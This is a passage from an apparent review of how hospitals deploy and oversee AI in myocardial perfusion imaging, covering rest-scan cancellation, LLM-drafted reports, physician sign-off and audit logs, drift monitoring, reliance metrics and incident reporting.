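The evidence is more direct for stress-only scans that human readers judged normal. Eisenberg and colleagues cite studies of more than 20,000 patients, in which those with normal stress-only scans did as well as those with normal stress and rest scans. Giourgouli (2025), in *Long term prognosis of normal stress only gated*, likewise concludes that a normal stress-only scan identifies low-risk patients who may not need further aggressive tests. These findings support skipping the rest scan when the stress scan is accurately read as normal, whether by a person or an algorithm, but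 they don't show that an algorithm reads scans well enough.

### Who could authorize the cancellation

A physician can view the stress images, from another building if necessary, and authorize the cancellation. This is the clearest arrangement, but laboratories have found it difficult to staff.

A trained technologist is the next best choice to decide whether a patient needs a rest scan. In the study by Trägårdh and colleagues, technologists at a Swedish hospital reviewed 82 training cases and then had to pass a 20-case test with at most one mistake. They could answer "rest scan", "no rest scan" or "uncertain". They were uncertain about 14 of 121 patients and agreed with the physician on duty about 103 of the other 107. The physician wanted a rest scan for two of the 62 patients the technologists would have sent home, and one of those two turned out to have reduced blood flow under stress.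 The share of patients who had a rest scan was 56.2 percent before the hospital let technologists decide and 56.4 percent after.

The technologists could also consult decision-support software, and one of the researchers owned shares in the company that made it. More importantly, the hospital did stress and rest scans on different days. It told patients that it might call them back, so sending someone home too early meant a phone call and a delay. In a laboratory that does both scans on the same day, the patient may have traveled for hours and taken the day off work.

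Eisenberg and colleagues propose letting the algorithm authorize canceling the rest scan, with a physician reviewing everything later. They note that the patient can return for the scan on another day. However, a technologist would still have to check the outlines before the software calculated a score, and could judge the images as well with little extra effort.

A reasonable rule would cancel the rest scan only if a trained technologist judges the stress images normal and the algorithm also classifies them as normal. A physician would decide all other cases, and if she couldn't be reached, the patient would have the rest scan. One named physician should approve this rule and answer for its results, since she is delegating a decision that used to be hers. Every patient who goes home early should know that they may be called back.

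The later review also has to be independent of the AI score. If the physician opens a study and finds no rest images, she already knows that the score was low. The viewing software could prevent this by showing only the stress images for every patient until she has recorded her initial read, then revealing whether there are rest images.

Laboratories can also avoid many rest scans without AI. *The impact of attenuation correction and prone positioning* (2025), by Maria Alwan and colleagues, found that combining CT correction with a scan of the patient lying face down reduced the need for rest imaging by nearly half. The analysis covered 14,274 patients with normal stress scans, according to ASNC's *Now in JNC Best Practices for SPECT MPI* (2025). Both techniques add to the evidence the physician can judge from, unlike automatic cancellation, which reduces it.

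### Hospitals without an expert reader

AI may help most in hospitals where nobody reads many heart scans. Sciagrà and colleagues describe a study by Chiba and coworkers in which beginners using AI became as accurate as experts, especially on scans with fairly limited abnormalities.

The same hospitals have the weakest oversight. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, false alarms misled inexperienced readers far more than experts, and a hospital without an expert has nobody to notice if the tool works badly on the hospital's camera. Li and Wang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, argue that a benefit to inexperienced users should be tested rather than assumed. They also point out that in live ultrasound scanning the operator chooses which images the AI receives. In a nuclear cardiology laboratory,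 the technologist similarly affects the AI's input by positioning the patient and correcting the outlines, so without a skilled technologist even a good classifier will get poor data.

Remote review is the best remedy where the internet connection and budget allow it. The remote physician needs the raw views, moving pictures and uncorrected images, because with only a polar map and an AI score she can't check much more than the local doctor can.

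If the expert can't read every scan, the hospital might send her only those where the local doctor and the AI disagree. With 10 scans a day and disagreement on a fifth of them, she would read two a day. But a doctor who defers to the AI will rarely disagree with it, so the less independent the local doctor is, the fewer scans the expert will see. The hospital therefore has to lock the local doctor's initial read before showing the AI result, and should also send the expert a random sample of the scans where the two agreed.

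The other option is to restrict how the AI is used. A hospital without an expert could use it to draw outlines, flag patient movement and decide which scans the remote physician should read first, but not to issue a final result. The hospital should also do the rest scan unless a qualified person has seen the stress images, because the extra images will help whoever eventually reads the study.

Strict limits can also harm patients. If the nearest expert has a three-month backlog, some patients will have heart attacks while they wait, and an AI-assisted reading by a general cardiologist may be much better than none. In that case, the hospital could issue a provisional report that says no expert has read the scan, names the doctor responsible for the report, and gives a date for the expert review. Patients with severe symptoms should get further care even if the provisional result is normal.

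## Drafting, signing and recording the report

The referring doctor usually relies on the written report without opening the scan. Software can now write most of that report, either by applying fixed rules to the scores or by having an LLM compose the text. The two methods fail in different ways, which affects how the signing physician should check a draft.

### Reports written by fixed rules

Wiefels and colleagues mention a rule-based system for perfusion scans, the AI-driven Structured Reporting System (AIsR), which its developers built into heart-scan software at Emory University in Atlanta. For each of the 17 segments, the program estimates the probability p that uptake is abnormal and converts it into a certainty:

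certainty = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The certainty is negative if the segment looks normal. A probability of 89 percent gives a certainty of 0.50, and 75 percent gives 0.19. The program treats any certainty between −0.2 and 0.2 as equivocal.

The program then scores each segment from 0 to 4. If the laboratory has images with and without attenuation correction, the program keeps the more normal score. Further rules adjust the scores for evidence such as poor wall thickening. The program then compares the certainty of four descriptions of how a defect changes at rest (completely reversible, partially reversible, minimally reversible or fixed) and prints the most likely one. It also stores each step, so a physician who doubts a sentence can trace it back to a score or a rule.

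The developers tested AIsR on 1,000 consecutive patients scanned between 2008 and 2010. They compared its text for each patient with the report that one of nine Emory experts had dictated at the time, not with angiography. The experts had reported CAD in 247 patients and ischemia (muscle that gets too little blood only under stress) in 120. The program's findings matched theirs on CAD in 820 patients and on ischemia in 880.

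These figures are less impressive than they look, because a program that called every scan normal would have agreed with the experts about CAD in 753 patients and about ischemia in 880. The program did better than that, but its agreement was only fair to moderate, with a kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, of 0.32 to 0.52.

Experts also disagree with each other. A tenth expert reread the last 100 scans, and the program matched the original reports about as well as this expert did, but only when set to count equivocal segments as normal. It did significantly worse with either of its two other settings. A physician who signs such reports should know which setting the laboratory uses, because with the best-performing one, the program may initially label a segment normal despite a 75 percent probability that it is abnormal.

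### Reports composed by language models

An LLM can combine the scores with the patient's history and earlier reports in readable prose. But if it invents a finding, there is no rule to look up that would explain why. *Towards Integrated Clinical-Computational Nuclear Medicine* (Farhadi, Esfahani and colleagues, 2025) described automated reporting in the field as still mostly at the proof-of-concept stage.

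The most direct test on heart scans is small. Keskin and Oğuz (2026), in *ChatGPT-4-Based Automated Preliminary Clinical Reporting in Myocardial Perfusion Imaging*, gave ChatGPT-4 a physician's written findings for 30 patients and asked it for a report. It never saw the images. Two nuclear medicine physicians rated the accuracy of the reports from 1 to 5:

| Type of scan | Patients | ChatGPT-4 (median) | Physicians (median) |
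|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Ischemia, one artery | 10 | 4 | 5 |
| Old heart attack | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Ischemia, several arteries | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Attenuation or other artifact | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Mixed | 2 | 3 | 4 |

A cardiologist deciding whether to order an angiogram would need to know which artery is affected and whether multivessel disease is possible. In 8 of the 14 patients with ischemia, the draft mentioned a "temporary reduction in blood flow" without naming the artery. In 3 of the 4 patients with ischemia in several arteries' territories, it didn't raise the possibility of multivessel disease.

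The design of the comparison favored the physicians because the raters knew which reports came from ChatGPT-4 and judged them against reports they had written themselves. The model, GPT-4 Turbo, was also more than two years old when Keskin and Oğuz used it, and newer models may well do better.

LLMs did better in a blinded comparison by Khatami, Abbaspour-Raddakheli and colleagues (2026), *Exploring the Role of AI in Enhancing Nuclear Medicine Report Impressions*. The study covered the closing summaries of 200 PET/CT reports on cancer patients, half of the summaries written by trainees and half by ChatGPT-4o. Raters considered 92 percent of the AI summaries correct, against 91 percent of the trainees', and found the AI's more complete, though often too long. A summary counted as correct if it was consistent with the findings a trainee had already written, so one that left out a tumor the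 trainee had overlooked would still have counted as correct.

Khatami and colleagues also report that the AI used stronger terms of certainty than the trainees, averaging 4.23 against 3.69 on a scale from 0 to 5. The difference arises because summaries with no such term scored 0, and the trainees left the term out more often (in 19 percent of summaries, against 6 percent for the AI). Among summaries that included one, the averages work out at about 4.5 for the AI and 4.6 for the trainees, so the AI's terms were no stronger.

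Some models also draft reports directly from the image. *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025) found at least one faulty sentence in 12.3 percent of AI drafts and in 11.0 percent of radiologists' own reports. In a prospective study described in *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, junior radiologists who started from an AI draft wrote slightly better reports than those who had no draft (4.36 against 4.12 out of 5).

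Invented findings are less common than clumsy wording but more dangerous. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, cardiologists noted hallucinations in 8 of 107 cases. In one, the model described a left ventricular abnormality that was not in the imaging report it was given. In another, it confused exercise measurements with resting ones. The same mistake could cause a perfusion report to describe muscle at risk as an old scar.

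### How much time drafts save

The best evidence on reporting time comes from use in clinical practice. In *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025) followed radiologists in a 12-hospital American system who used AI drafts for 11,980 X-rays. The average time per report fell from 189 to 160 seconds. The same reduction would save a physician with 30 reports a day about 15 minutes daily.

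Radiologists added a correction after signing to 17 of these reports, compared with 16 of the same number before the drafts were introduced. This is weak evidence of safety, because radiologists can correct an error only if someone notices it. Khatami and colleagues cite everyday error rates of 3 to 5 percent in radiology, more than 20 times the correction rate here. A blinded review of 800 reports by Huang and colleagues provides better evidence, and it found no difference in accuracy.

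Other results on time are mixed. In *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting*, suggested text cut writing time by 8 percent overall, which wasn't statistically significant, and by 18 percent for complex reports. Radiologists who accepted more suggestions saved more time, which could mean the suggestions were good or those radiologists checked less. A systematic review of 101 studies by Huang, Zhu and Ni (2026), *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, judged none to be at low risk of bias. In one of the studies, AI shortened the reading of brain scans from 61 to 53 seconds, but drafted summaries took longer to edit.

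### How many errors a reviewer catches

A hospital that relies on physicians to correct drafts needs to know how many errors they miss. *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (Acosta, Dogra and colleagues, 2024) used simulated drafts of chest CT reports, half of which contained one to three planted errors. Three readers finished faster with the drafts (a median of 435 seconds instead of 573), and their final reports contained about as many serious errors as those they wrote from a standard template. But there were only about 30 reports of each kind, and the published results don't show how many of the planted errors remained in the final reports.

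In proofreading tests, radiologists miss some of the errors in reports. In *Error Detection and Correction in Chinese Radiology Reports Using Large Language Models*, radiologists found 78 to 80 percent of errors. In *RadMatch* (2026), they logged an average of 1.3 errors in reports with one or two planted errors, but only 4.2 in reports with five to seven. A reviewer who has already corrected four errors in a draft therefore has reason to keep checking for more.

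If 10 of every 100 drafts contain one error and the physician catches 80 percent of those errors, two faulty reports go out under the physician's name. The real number would probably be higher, because the people in these tests knew their job was to find errors, while a physician at the end of a long list mainly wants to finish it.

Reviewing a draft also differs from writing a report. A physician who writes a sentence about the inferior wall has to decide what she thinks of it, but she can accept a drafted sentence without deciding anything. If the draft leaves the wall out, nothing on the page prompts her to think about it. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes, points out that a reviewer can find an omission only by recognizing that something is absent. Fluent prose may make the problem worse by sounding more certain than the evidence allows. *Augmentation or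 erosion?* calls this plausible but found no study that had tested it directly.

Showing reviewers the evidence behind a draft seems to help them find errors, but it slows them down. In *Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* (2026), one radiologist reviewed 100 AI-generated X-ray reports and found significant errors in 8. Two weeks later, with the model's region-by-region reasoning on screen, the same radiologist found errors in those 8 and in 3 more. The median review time rose from 24.5 to 42.5 seconds. Seeing the same X-rays a second time may account for some of the improvement.

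Hospitals can also have a second LLM proofread the report, but most of its flags are false alarms. The best of three methods in *Improving Radiology Report Error Detection Using a Multipass Large Language Model* flagged 88 of 1,000 reports, about 14 of them correctly. An LLM that sees only the text can detect that the findings mention the anterior wall and the conclusion mentions the inferior wall, but it can't detect a defect that the report omits.

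### What the signature attests

When a trainee in a US teaching hospital drafts the interpretation of a scan, Medicare pays the supervising physician only if she has personally reviewed both the images and the draft; countersigning isn't enough. If hers is the only signature, Medicare assumes she interpreted the scan herself. The rule doesn't mention AI, but an AI-drafted report has only one signature, so the physician who signs it is in effect claiming to have read the scan.

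The Intersocietal Accreditation Commission, which accredits nuclear cardiology laboratories in the United States, also requires the interpreting physician to review and sign the final report. Elnaeem notes that a professional standard in ultrasound requires the final report to document any significant discrepancy with the preliminary one. Elnaeem found no framework that transfers any accountability to software.

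By signing the report, the physician attests that she has examined the images and adopts every sentence as her own. She doesn't guarantee that the diagnosis is right, since a careful reader can be wrong. Nor can she reasonably attest that the denoiser works, which is the responsibility of the person who approved it for the hospital.

### A check before signing

The physician should write her own one-line conclusion before she opens the draft. She can then go through the draft part by part:

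| Part of the report | Check it against | Errors to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Patient and protocol | The name on the images, the referral, and the technologist's record of tracer, dose and stress test | Another patient's history, the wrong kind of stress, a rest scan that never took place |
| Image quality | The film of raw views and the alignment of any CT | "Good quality" as a stock phrase, no mention of movement or denoising |
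| Perfusion | Her own segment scores and the slices | The wrong wall, stress and rest swapped, a missing defect |
| Function | The moving pictures and the software's outline of the ventricle | An ejection fraction based on a bad outline or copied from an old report |
| Earlier scans | The old images as well as the old report | "Unchanged" when no earlier scan exists, a change caused by new software |
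| Conclusion | The findings and the referring doctor's question | Ischemia that the findings don't support, multivessel disease left out, no answer to the question |

Checking each statement in the draft against the images catches invented statements, but to catch omissions the physician has to start from her segment scores and check that the text mentions each abnormal segment. The reporting software can help by listing every segment she scored above 0 that the draft doesn't mention. It should also insert the numbers directly from the database so that the LLM can't change them.

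The conclusion deserves the most time because it is often the only part a busy cardiologist reads, and because ChatGPT-4 left out multivessel disease there.

### What to record

Wiefels and colleagues propose an audit log that records the model version, the input data, the result, and whether the physician followed or overrode it. The version matters because an update can change the result for the same scan. The log also includes the input data because a classifier may have used a badly outlined ventricle that someone corrected afterwards.

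The fourth entry is too coarse by itself. If the log shows that the physician "followed" an abnormal result, she may have already called the scan abnormal, or she may have called it normal and changed her mind when she saw the score. The first case is agreement, while the second might be automation bias. The log should therefore also contain her initial read, the time she recorded it, and her reason for any change or override.

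If an LLM wrote the draft, the hospital should keep the draft as well as the signed report. The system that Huang and colleagues studied does this. Its records show that radiologists changed the equivalent of 31 words for every 100 in the typical chest draft, and 63 in drafts for other parts of the body. Such figures show how much a physician rewrote, though not whether she looked at the scan. (Pooled over many patients, the logs can also reveal a failing tool.)

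It takes time to type a reason for each changed read or disagreement with the AI, but if these occur on 18 percent of the 30 scans a physician reads each day, she will write only about five. She has to write each reason before signing, and the system should prevent later edits, because a reason added after the patient has a heart attack will look like an excuse.

### Whether the log protects the physician

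Wiefels and colleagues call such logs vital for legal defense, but a patient's lawyer can also read them. How courts will treat them is largely untested.

A log helps a physician who had good reasons and turned out to be wrong, because few physicians remember one scan among thousands two years later. It can also show what was on the screen. In the Virginia case about the missed oxygen monitoring, the claim against the software company depended on what the surgeon could see when she signed the order.

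The software's log exposes a physician to blame if she wrote "clinical judgment" under every override or signed 40 reports in 20 minutes. Some of that blame would be unfair, because a physician who signs a draft soon after opening it might have studied the images an hour earlier. Physicians may also open the raw views only because they know the software records it.

The best argument against keeping a log is that hindsight can make even a careful override look like an ignored warning. But the hospital's image archive or the vendor's server may have stored the AI result anyway, so a physician who doesn't record her reasons may face a record of the warning without a record of her response. On balance, the log protects careful physicians and exposes careless ones, as a patient would want.

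### A worked case: overriding a flag on the inferior wall

A fictional 58-year-old man has exercise and rest SPECT scans because of chest pain. On the uncorrected stress images, the physician sees slightly reduced uptake in the basal and mid inferior segments. She scores each segment 1, for a summed stress score (SSS) of 2. The rest images look the same, so the summed difference score is 0. She records "probably normal".

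The software then reveals the classifier's result, a 64 percent probability of obstructive CAD, with the inferior wall highlighted. She replays the raw views and sees the diaphragm overlapping the bottom of the heart, but no movement and no tracer in the nearby gut. The defect is no worse under stress than at rest, which is evidence against ischemia, and the wall thickens normally, which is evidence against a scar. The defect also disappears after CT attenuation correction, and the CT lines up with the heart.

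She overrides the classifier and writes in the report:

> There is a mild inferior defect (SSS 2) that is unchanged at rest and disappears after attenuation correction. Wall thickening is normal. These findings are most consistent with attenuation by the diaphragm. There is no evidence of ischemia. The AI software flagged this region, and I disagree for the reasons given.

The log entry looks like this:

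| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model version | Perfusion classifier 3.2 |
| Input | Uncorrected stress and rest polar maps, outlines checked |
| Initial read (10:42) | SSS 2, rest score 2, probably normal |
| AI output (shown at 10:43) | 64 percent probability of obstructive CAD, inferior wall |
| Followed or overridden | Overridden |
| Final read (10:51) | SSS 2, normal |
| Reason | Diaphragm over inferior wall on raw views; defect fixed; thickening normal; absent after correction; CT aligned |

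Before signing, she has to make sure the drafting tool used her final read. If it used the classifier's output instead, the conclusion may still mention possible inferior ischemia.

If the man has a heart attack a year later, a second physician can reopen the scan and check each reason. If the CT turns out to have been misaligned and the correction hid a real defect, the first physician made an identifiable mistake and can explain how. If every reason holds up, the disease probably wasn't visible enough on the scan for a careful reader to find. An entry that said only "overridden" would make these two possibilities much harder to tell apart.

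### What to tell the referring physician

Whether to include the sentence about the AI in that report is debatable. The argument for including it is that the cardiologist who ordered the scan knows things the reader doesn't. If the man's pain is typical of angina, the cardiologist might want another test, and the disagreement is a small additional reason to order one.

The argument against including the sentence is that it may lead to tests the man doesn't need. British cardiologists said they would most often respond to a contradiction from AI by ordering more investigations, and a referring doctor with no access to the raw views has even less basis for dismissing it. The sentence also lengthens the report and may make the physician seem unsure of her conclusion. She also has a personal reason to leave it out, because mock jurors are harder on radiologists who overrule a correct warning.

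A sensible rule is to disclose whatever could change how the referring doctor uses the report. That always includes denoising with a reduced dose, AI attenuation correction and AI-enhanced scores, because someone will later compare this scan with the next one, and a change of software can look like a change in the patient. The report should also include an overruled AI result, with the reason beside it, if the decision was close. In the fictional case, all the evidence agrees, so the sentence about the overruled result is optional, but it would be worth keeping if the physician had lacked the CT correction. The log should record that an LLM arranged her findings into paragraphs, but the report doesn't need to mention this if she checked them.

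### What to tell the patient

Laws differ on whether hospitals must tell patients that AI was used in their reports, and Texas requires it. Where the hospital has a choice, it has reason to tell patients because the body and the data are theirs, and some would object or ask questions. Patients who instead find out later from their records may also trust the hospital less.

The case against telling patients about AI use is that nobody tells them which program reconstructed their images, although it affects the result just as much. A general notice that "we may use AI" gives a patient nothing to decide, especially if the hospital cannot read the scan without it. An anxious patient may also think that a physician who overruled the AI missed a diagnosis.

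These arguments are stronger against a vague notice than against a specific one. Patients can use information about what will happen to them. If the laboratory gives a lower dose because software will clean up the image, or sends people home early partly because of an algorithm's output, it should tell patients before the scan and explain what happens if the result is unclear. It should also name the physician who will read the scan. If AI contributed to an error that harmed a patient, the physician owes the patient an explanation that includes the AI's role.

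Some hospitals may want an LLM to write the patient's letter as well. *Development and Clinical Evaluation of a Large Language Model–Based System* tested plain-language versions of heart ultrasound reports, and one of them wrongly implied that the patient had received a pacemaker. The physician should check the letter against the signed report as carefully as she checked the report against the scan, because the patient is less likely than a cardiologist to notice a mistake.

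## Monitoring the tool and its readers in use

Once a hospital pools the logs behind its signed reports, it can check whether an AI tool still performs as it did in testing and whether physicians still question it. It has to measure these separately because the accuracy of the final reports depends on both. If a new camera makes a classifier miss more disease but physicians catch the extra misses, the reports stay accurate and nobody notices the fault until a busy month when physicians catch fewer. It's also possible that the classifier works as before but physicians gradually stop replaying the raw views.

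*Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026), guidance for British hospitals from the Royal College of Radiologists, divides monitoring into people, process and product. These cover how readers use the tool, whether it receives every scan it should and returns results promptly, and how accurate it is. In an illustrative case from the guidance, a radiographer noticed an abnormality on a child's head CT but didn't alert anyone, assuming the AI would. The tool wasn't approved for children, so it didn't move the scan up the queue, and the report came hours late. Accuracy figures would not have revealed this failure, because nobody had misread anything.

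### When the scanner changes and the tool doesn't

Model drift is a fall in a tool's performance as scanners, protocols or patients change. The college's best example comes from a breast screening service, where a software upgrade to the mammography machines tripled the share of women the AI flagged. The AI itself had not changed. The monthly share rose from between 8 and 13 percent to between 24 and 39 percent, while the first radiologist's recall rate stayed at roughly 3 to 8 percent. Four machines received the upgrade on different dates, and the AI's rate jumped on each machine at its own date, so a change in the women is an unlikely explanation. (The guidance says the upgrade pushed the rate to nearly 50 percent, but that figure comes from the vendor's original cutoff, applied to the whole three years.)

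The vendor fixed the problem by setting one cutoff for images made before the upgrade and a higher one for images made after it. With the new cutoffs, the AI flagged 13 percent of women and 91 percent of the cancers that screening had detected.

A heart laboratory could cause the same kind of shift by installing new reconstruction software, cutting the tracer dose or switching from technetium-99m to thallium-201. The model in *Decoding the Myocardium* has a separate output for each tracer because a network trained on one may be inaccurate on the other. Li and Wang describe a test in which only the imaging equipment changed. A model analyzed the same 100 slides of thyroid cells twice, with an AUC of 0.978 on images from a slide scanner and 0.895 on smartphone photographs.

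A change in the mix of patients can look like a fault in the tool, because a larger share of its flags are false alarms when fewer patients have the disease. If a new clinic refers milder cases, physicians may complain that the classifier has become worse, although its sensitivity and specificity have not changed.

The hospital therefore needs a test that isolates each kind of change:

| What changed | How to test it |
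|---|---|
| The AI's software version | Run the old and new versions on the same past scans |
| The camera, reconstruction or dose | Scan a test object with known defects, then run the AI silently on new patients |
| The tracer | Run the AI silently on scans made with the new tracer |
| The patients | Compare accuracy within similar groups, such as women referred for chest pain |

The first test is to run the old and new versions on the same scans, which takes little effort and can reveal important differences. The Royal College of Radiologists describes a hospital that did this for an update to software that measures lung nodules on CT. The two versions disagreed about the number of nodules in 80 percent of cases. In about 20 percent of patients, the difference in measured size was large enough to change the follow-up.

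Hospitals can also share the work. *Monitoring AI Software Updates in Mammography* reports on a study that ran two versions of one commercial product on a national quality assurance scheme's test sets, which many trained readers had also read. The international reference set that the IAEA group proposes could serve the same purpose in nuclear cardiology.

### Locked tools and planned updates

*AEGIS*, a 2026 paper on regulating medical AI, explains that AI models can adapt but that companies generally lock them before sale. A locked model gives the same result for the same scan until the company releases a new version. China forbids medical devices to learn during use, according to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*. Wiefels and colleagues write that AI tools differ from traditional software "because they adapt to new data", which is misleading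 about the products a hospital can buy.

A hospital that mistakes a locked classifier for an adaptive one may expect it to adjust to a new camera by itself. But a locked classifier stays the same while the images change, so its performance drifts. The IAEA group is still right to advise continuous monitoring, and it attributes drift to changes in equipment, patients and protocols, which fits locked tools well.

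A regulator may not review every update a company releases. In the United States, a company can submit a predetermined change control plan with its original application. The FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar transcript, explains that the plan has to describe the intended changes, how the company will make and test them, and their risks and benefits. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the company can make those changes without a new submission, as long as the updated product passes the tests in the plan. A company without a plan has to decide whether each change is significant enough to need a new submission.

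Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose lung fibrosis, is one example. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to its locked model under the authorized plan. The new version had to meet the same sensitivity and specificity targets as the original, on patients whose scans the company had not used for retraining. It also had to do no worse than the old version in subgroups. These tests are sensible, but a hospital can't learn from them how the new version performs on its own scanner.

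The FDA's guidance also covers models that update automatically, according to the engineering firm StarFish Medical, so keeping models "locked" is more a current practice than a permanent rule. The EU's AI Act has a similar exception for planned changes. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act doesn't specify how precisely a company must define these changes in advance.

A hospital should ask the vendor whether a product has a change plan and require notice of every new version. The American College of Radiology's *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)* says vendors should give customers this notice before deploying the version. If the software updates without notice, the hospital will be using a version it hasn't approved.

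### Why a high agreement rate says little

The American College of Radiology suggests tracking how often physicians override a tool, to find physicians who need training and models that perform badly. The override rate alone can't separate these two problems, because a physician who never overrides an excellent tool has the same rate as one who never overrides a poor tool. The hospital also has to know whether physicians were right to accept or override the tool's output.

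Suppose a laboratory reads 1,000 scans, and the physicians' initial reads agree with the AI on 880 and disagree on 120. Later evidence shows that the AI was right in 80 of the disagreements and the physicians in 40. After seeing the AI result, the physicians switch to its answer in 60 of the 80 cases where it was right and 15 of the 40 where it was wrong.

- **Over-reliance** is the share of cases in which the physician was right but switched to the AI's wrong answer: 15/40, or 37.5 percent.
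- **Under-reliance** is the share in which the AI was right but the physician kept a wrong answer: 20/80, or 25 percent.
- **Net gain** is the number of corrected reads minus the number of spoiled ones: 60 − 15, or 45 more correct reads.

The physicians end up right in 85 of the 120 cases. They were right in 40 before they saw the AI result, and would have been right in 80 if they had always followed it. They are therefore slightly more accurate than the AI alone, even though they gave up more than a third of their initially correct answers.

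Their final reports agree with the AI on 955 of the 1,000 scans. Two other laboratories could have exactly the same rate:

| | Laboratory A | Laboratory B | Laboratory C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched when the AI was right (of 80) | 60 | 50 | 35 |
| Switched when the AI was wrong (of 40) | 15 | 25 | 40 |
| Final agreement with the AI | 95.5% | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| Over-reliance | 37.5% | 62.5% | 100% |
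| Under-reliance | 25% | 37.5% | 56% |
| Net gain in correct reads | 45 | 25 | −5 |

Laboratory C would be better off without the AI, but its agreement rate looks as reassuring as Laboratory A's.

These measures are too imprecise to rank individual physicians. With 15 switches in 40 cases, the 95 percent interval for over-reliance runs from about 24 to 53 percent. If five physicians shared the work equally, each would have only eight such cases. A laboratory should pool the figures and discuss individual cases with the physicians who read them. If it uses the rates for discipline, physicians may start entering cautious initial reads that are easy to defend, which would ruin the data.

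### Errors that the physician and the AI share

Over-reliance and under-reliance cover only disagreements. When the AI and the physician both call a diseased heart normal, the log records a routine agreement.

The Royal College of Radiologists' sample audit, which looks for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays, misses errors that the AI and the report share, because it investigates only cases in which they differ and counts agreement as correct. If the same method were applied to heart scans from 100 patients with obstructive CAD, the AI and the signed reports might both detect the disease in 75 patients, only the AI in 5, only the reports in 7, and neither in 13. The AI's true sensitivity would be 80 percent, but the audit would report 80/87, or 92 percent, because it would not identify the 13 patients missed by both.

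The college says that an audit meant only to detect change may not need the truth about every case, as long as the method stays the same. But in such an audit, the AI can appear to improve because the physicians using it have become worse. Suppose they become more deferential and stop making 5 of the 7 diagnoses that the AI misses. The reports now detect 77 patients instead of 82, yet the audited sensitivity of the AI rises to 80/82, or 98 percent.

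The hospital can find shared errors only by checking some of the agreed cases against outside evidence. There are three practical sources:

- **Angiography** gives the firmest answer about narrowed arteries, but few patients with agreed normal scans have it.
- **Follow-up** can cover everyone. As in the silent run before purchase, the hospital can search its records for later heart attacks and angiograms, although it will miss patients who went to another hospital.
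- **Blinded rereading** is quicker. A second physician reads a random sample without seeing the AI result or the first report. Kaiser, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of artificial intelligence in nuclear medicine*, recommend several independent, blinded reads under common criteria where no real ground truth exists.

Rereading a sample of 150 agreed normal scans a year, or about three a week, would take 15 hours at 6 minutes each. If 2 percent of such scans contained a defect that the second physician would recognize, the sample would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one (1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰). Even if the second physician found no defects in the sample, the laboratory could still be missing some.

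Rereading can't catch every error, because the second physician may make the same mistake, for example when all three main arteries are badly narrowed. The laboratory should therefore reread extra cases from groups in which shared errors are likely, such as patients whose ventricle looks larger after stress.

### Who can stop the tool

The Royal College of Radiologists wants each department to name one person responsible for monitoring, who reports regularly to the clinical director. The American College of Radiology says a governance group, including at least one physician who uses the tools, should oversee monitoring and retire tools. The physician who proposed a tool should not belong to the group, which is sensible because people are often reluctant to admit that a tool they chose has failed.

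A nuclear cardiology laboratory needs both a named person and a group to oversee its AI tools. The named person should be able to suspend a tool the same day, but only the group should be able to restart it. The laboratory should also monitor its denoisers. The American practice parameter excludes AI that operates only within the scanner, such as image reconstruction, so a laboratory that followed only that document could leave out the tool whose errors physicians find hardest to see.

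In *First Practice Parameter for Imaging AI* (2026), the American College of Radiology tells hospitals to "define stop rules" but gives no thresholds. The British guidance gives an example in which disagreement between the AI and physicians rises from 3 to 8 percent over two audits, and the department might review the affected cases and monitor more closely. Whether chance could explain that rise depends on the number of scans. With 100 scans per audit, disagreements rise from 3 to 8. If the underlying rate had not changed, 11 disagreements would still split at least that unevenly, in either direction, about 23 percent of the time. With 1,000 scans per audit, the same percentage rise would be very unlikely to occur by chance.

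A laboratory could start with rules like these:

| Warning sign | Response |
|---|---|
| A new software version that nobody has tested locally | Suspend the tool at once |
| An AI result attached to the wrong patient | Suspend the tool at once |
| A flag rate outside its usual range | Look for a change of camera, protocol or patients; suspend if nobody can explain it |
| A cluster of similar misses | Suspend the tool for that kind of scan and review past reports |
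| Rising over-reliance while the tool's accuracy is stable | Retrain the physicians and change how the screen presents the result |

For the third rule, the laboratory can calculate the usual range of the monthly flag rate. If a classifier averages 25 percent flagged on 600 scans a month, chance alone will rarely move the monthly rate outside about 20 to 30 percent. This check requires no angiograms, and it would have detected the mammography upgrade within a month.

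A laboratory can easily suspend a classifier, since physicians can read without it. If it suspends a denoiser used to allow lower doses, it has to return to full doses with the next patient. It also has to decide which earlier patients to call back, because it has no full-count images of them to reread.

### Reporting an incident

If an AI error may have harmed a patient, the named person should first save the scan, the software version and the log, because an update could make the error impossible to reproduce. An incident report then has to go to both the company and the regulator.

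British hospitals report incidents to the medicines regulator, the MHRA, through its Yellow Card scheme. The Royal College of Radiologists tells them to report independently of the vendor and to include events that almost caused an injury or that affected a diagnosis. US hospitals must tell both the FDA and the manufacturer about deaths that a device may have caused, and must tell the manufacturer about serious injuries. Physicians' offices, where many American heart scans take place, are exempt but can report voluntarily. Once the EU's AI Act applies to medical devices, its Article 26 will require hospitals to report serious incidents first to the company and then to the authorities.

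Incident reports are poor at revealing drift. *AEGIS* notes that the FDA's database of adverse events can't capture a gradual decline in performance, because it isn't a reportable event. If a classifier's sensitivity slips from 85 to 75 percent, each extra miss looks like the ordinary misses that every test has. A hospital that finds such a decline in its own audit should still tell the vendor and ask whether other customers have seen it.

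### Registries in 2025 and 2026

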